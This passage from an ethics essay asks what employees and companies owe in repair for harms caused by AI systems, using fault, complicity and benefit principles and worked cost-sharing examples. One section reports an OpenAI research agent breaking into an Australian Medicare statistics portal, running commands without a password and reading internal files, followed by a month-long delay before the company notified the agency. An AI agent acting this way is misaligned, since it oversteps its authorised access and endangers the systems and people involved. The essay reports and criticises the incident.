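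Kelly therefore holds that someone owes repair if her conduct was faulty enough that it would be morally better for her to bear the costs than for the victims or uninvolved outsiders to do so. The release manager may have been exhausted, badly trained and afraid of his boss. This might persuade us not to punish him, but it is no reason to make the patients pay their own hospital bills.

She extends the test to people who act together. Like Kutz, she holds that someone can be complicit without making a difference to the outcome. She adds that playing a small part reduces a person's blame but doesn't remove the obligation to help repair the harm. By contrast, the last driver to cross the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis before it collapsed may have added the weight that broke it, but he had no common plan with the other drivers and isn't even slightly at fault.

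Kelly suggests that, outside the criminal law, it may be enough that a member accepts benefits indirectly connected with the wrong, such as money or status. This criterion would include nearly everyone who holds shares in a frontier developer. It is more useful for deciding whom to ask first than for showing that a faultless person owes much. If one manager secretly waived one test, the engineer is almost as innocent as any taxpayer. Her part in the enterprise is a reason to ask her before the taxpayer, but it supports asking for an afternoon spent recovering logs, not for her savings. The company should be asked before either of them, since it did the wrong and has the money.

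### What an employee can do alone

| Act | What an employee can do alone | What requires the company |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the victims | Report what she saw to her managers and, if they do nothing, to the victim or a regulator | Give a full account from records that no single employee can see |
| Apologising | Apologise for her own conduct | Apologise for the company's conduct through someone with authority to speak for it |
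| Compensating | Give her own time or money | Pay from company funds and accept legal liability |
| Correcting the system | Repair the code or test she controls, and warn her successor about faults | Withdraw or retrain the model, and change the rules for releases |

An employee acting alone can do more about disclosure than about the other parts of repair. The engineer can't withdraw the medical model, but she can hand over the test log. Disclosure is also often necessary for the other parts, because victims can't claim compensation for harm they don't know about.

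### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

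OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of its agents' past behaviour. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on September 10. It emailed the agency's address for security tips from the public, and agency staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours.

The direct harm was small. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in warning the agency is more troubling. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So for a month, OpenAI's staff may have been the only people who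 could warn the agency. The weakness was still there, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that people had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The second explanation accounts for the choice of address but not for the month's delay. Wanting more facts is a good reason to wait a day or two. But the agency's staff confirmed the weakness by September 15, four days after they saw the email, so asking them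 for help in August would probably have been the quickest way to establish the facts.

### What staff who knew of the delay owed

Kwon spoke of "people" without saying who had decided to wait, so we can only say what someone in each position would have owed.

An analyst who finds the breach in the records should write it up accurately, send it to someone with the power to notify the agency, and point out that the weakness is still open. If she hears nothing for a week, she should ask again and then go to that person's superior. She has then met her duty as far as her own job goes.

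A manager who decides to wait needs a better reason each day, because he could easily send the agency a short warning that something may have happened and that details will follow. If he had no good reason to wait, he has committed a wrong separate from the breach. The fault principle is enough to hold him responsible for that wrong, without a theory of membership. Most of OpenAI's staff had no part in the delay and presumably learned of it from the news.

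The usual objections to going outside the company are weak in the analyst's case, because warning the agency that owns the faulty server doesn't reveal the fault to criminals. If her managers had ignored her for two weeks, I think most people would forgive her for sending a short email to the agency's tips address. She needn't have sacrificed her job to send it, because only statistics were at risk. If the server had held patients' records, two weeks would have been far too long to wait.

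### Who can apologise for whom

Kwon began his evidence to the hearing with an apology. "We should have handled our responsibilities better", he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He conceded that the response was "not good enough".

Kwon could apologise for OpenAI because the company had sent him to speak for it, whether or not he had anything to do with the delay. Sam Altman, who declined to appear, would have attracted more attention, but Kwon's authority was enough. An analyst who wrote to the agency to apologise would have spoken only for herself.

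Equally, Kwon's apology doesn't cover whoever held up the warning. If a manager delayed it without good reason, he still owes the agency his own apology, though it could be private. An employee who did nothing wrong can still feel something like the lorry driver's agent-regret and say she is sorry about what her company did, as long as nobody mistakes this for an admission of fault.

An apology is less convincing as a sign of remorse once the facts are public. OpenAI apologised publicly on September 29, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). By then, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already told reporters about the breach and complained about the late notice. But government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach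 before they were ready, so its public silence after September 10 is not clear evidence against the company.

### Corrections and new rules

Besides apologising, OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it was giving the affected organisations technical information to help them investigate and close weaknesses. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet improperly. He said this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and said it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for others. An employee who works on that search is helping to repair the harm, whether or not she was involved in the breaches.

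On November 10, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly, and is considering a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). HeadTopics reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

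These measures are aimed at companies, but a deadline would help an analyst in the same position. She could tell her manager that the company was about to break the law, which is easier than persuading him that it was behaving badly.

### Dividing 100,000 dollars

The agency's losses were mostly staff time, which OpenAI could easily pay for. It is harder to say who should pay when a company can't or won't, and when its owners include people who opposed what it did.

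Suppose a small company releases an untested model whose advice costs a patient $100,000. An executive approved the release. An engineer objected in writing but kept working on the model. A third employee joined afterwards. The three own the whole company, and their shares are worth $800,000, $150,000 and $50,000 respectively.

| Method | Executive | Engineer | New hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33,333 | $33,333 | $33,333 |
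| By benefit, measured by equity | $80,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| By fault | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

Equal shares look worst because they take about 4% of the executive's holding and 67% of the new hire's, though she wasn't there when the harm happened. But in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), the political philosopher Avia Pasternak defends something similar for states. She argues that people who willingly take part in their state should accept a share of what it owes, even if they opposed the policy, and that the state may spread the cost without measuring each citizen's contribution. For a company, measuring can cost more than the shares themselves. If 1,000 employees split $100,000, each pays $100, far less than it would cost to investigate each person's conduct.

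Her argument is weaker when only three people are involved and everyone knows what they did. Even a large company usually has better information than a state, since it knows who approved a release and how many shares it has given each employee. Willing participation also counts for less when an employee stays because of her visa.

Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, rejects equal shares and argues that members should pay in proportion to how far they are implicated in the wrong. One of her main examples is the inquiry into Australian banks that had forged customers' signatures and charged fees to dead people. It would be strange to charge a cashier who knew nothing about this the same amount as a director, even though both are equally members of the bank. Members can be implicated without being at fault, because Collins also wants to explain how citizens who have not wrongfully polluted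 can owe part of a polluting state's costs. On her view, the executive should pay the most, the engineer might owe something for continuing to work on the model, and the new hire would probably owe little or nothing.

Dividing the cost by fault is simplest when the executive can pay. But if he is bankrupt, the patient gets nothing, while two part-owners of the company keep everything they have.

### Benefiting from a wrong one opposed

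In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argues that an innocent person who gains from an injustice can owe something to its victims. Someone who sincerely condemns the injustice has reason to want its effects undone, so she can't consistently keep what she gained from it. She doesn't have to give up more than that gain, so she ends up no worse off than if the injustice had never happened.

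Robert Fullinwider argued against such duties in the 1970s. In his example, my neighbour pays a firm to resurface his drive, but a trickster sends the workers to my house, and I come home to a new drive I never asked for. Fullinwider thinks I don't owe my neighbour the price of it. This seems right if I would have to borrow the money, because I can't hand back the tarmac. But an engineer can sell her shares and give up exactly what she gained.

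Equity is a poor measure of that gain because most of a holding's value may have nothing to do with the wrong. Suppose skipping the test let the company launch early, and that this added $48,000 to the value of the executive's shares and $9,000 to the engineer's. The new hire received her shares later, at the higher price, so she gained nothing. On Butt's principle, the executive and the engineer should give up $57,000 between them. The principle doesn't cover the other $43,000, but the executive's fault justifies charging it to him. He then pays $91,000 in total, the engineer pays $9,000 and the new hire pays nothing.

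I find this the fairest of the divisions, even though it may seem harsh on the engineer, who was right. Her $9,000 came from the decision she opposed, and without it she would still have the other $141,000. If the share price fell back when the news broke, she has no gain left to surrender and owes nothing on this ground.

If the company simply pays the patient, its owners lose value in proportion to their shares, so the cost is divided as in the table's second row. The engineer loses $15,000 because of somebody else's decision. The company should still pay at once, because the patient shouldn't have to wait for the three of them to agree on who owes what. It can then recover money from the executive, perhaps from his bonus. At a real frontier developer, outside investors hold many of the shares and would bear much of the cost.

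### Pledges to give shares away

Some employees of AI companies have promised to give away much of their equity. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match.

These pledges are charity unless they are connected to a harm. If a driver injures a cyclist and donates the cost of the cyclist's treatment to a lifeboat service, the money may do a great deal of good, but the cyclist still has a hospital bill. Likewise, a large gift to a malaria charity doesn't reduce the $91,000 that the executive in the example owes.

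An employee who owes the patient repair can't give the money to the malaria charity instead, just as I can't repay a loan from a comfortable friend by giving the money to a poorer stranger. A consequentialist might object that the charity would save lives, while the patient would only recover some lost wages, but that objection would apply to every debt. An employee who owes nothing may give wherever she thinks best, and it would be unfair to complain that her generosity isn't repair.

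A pledge comes closer to repair if the donor sets aside part of it for people her company has injured, says that their injuries are the reason, and lets someone independent decide who receives that money. A gift to AI safety research may protect people from future harm, and correction is one kind of repair, but it gives nothing to anyone already hurt.

Pledges can also distort the donor's judgment. An engineer who plans to give away $2 million in unvested shares has a noble reason to stay in her job and to want the share price to rise. She could easily persuade herself that an early launch is good for the world's poor. But her pledge doesn't excuse harmful work done to earn the money, or make it safer to skip a test.

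### Victims whom nobody can name

Repair is hardest when nobody can identify the victims, as with the young people who may have lost first jobs to AI. No one knows whom to tell, an apology to a whole generation sounds absurd, and no individual can prove a loss. Repair was easier in the Medicare case because the agent left a record on one agency's server.

Suppose a company's tool causes five of 1,000 applicants to miss out on a job, and each of the five loses $40,000. The company could match the total loss of $200,000 by paying every applicant $200, but 995 people would receive money for an injury they never suffered, and the other five would get half a percent of what they lost. It would do better to fund five traineeships at $40,000 each and open them to all the applicants, because that repair would resemble the harm, even though the trainees might not be the people who lost out.

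Compensation funds work well when victims can come forward but fault is hard to prove. The United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They must show either that they have a listed injury that began within a set time or that the vaccine caused their injury. A similar list might help patients hurt by a medical model. It would be much harder to draw up for chatbots and suicide, which has many possible causes, and a graduate who never got an interview would have nothing to report in a claim.

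Australia offers two more approaches. In late November its parliament gave people a right to sue online services, including AI chatbots, that breach a new duty to reduce foreseeable harms, according to ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). The duty takes effect in late 2027. The right to sue will help people who know that a service injured them. A parliamentary committee has also recommended a scheme to pay creators when companies train AI models on their work. Such a scheme could raise money from the whole industry without anyone having to establish which engineer used which book, and in principle governments could use a similar scheme to pay for training young workers.

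If taxpayers finance a fund, the costs fall on people who did nothing wrong, which Kelly wanted to avoid. A levy on AI companies is better in this respect, though careful firms will pay for careless ones unless the levy rises with a company's record of accidents.

Insurance also makes sure that money is available, and an insurer that inspects its customers can charge the careless ones more. But liability policies commonly forbid the customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so an insured company may pay victims sooner but take longer to apologise. Insurance is no use against the worst catastrophes, which could bankrupt the insurer or leave nobody to make a claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that came from the same kind of risk, so that companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

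A fund would let an employee contribute without waiting for anyone to calculate her share, but she would still have a duty to tell people what she knows. If the infrastructure engineer gave $9,000 to the injured patients but kept the failed test log to herself, she would be withholding information they might not be able to get from anyone else.
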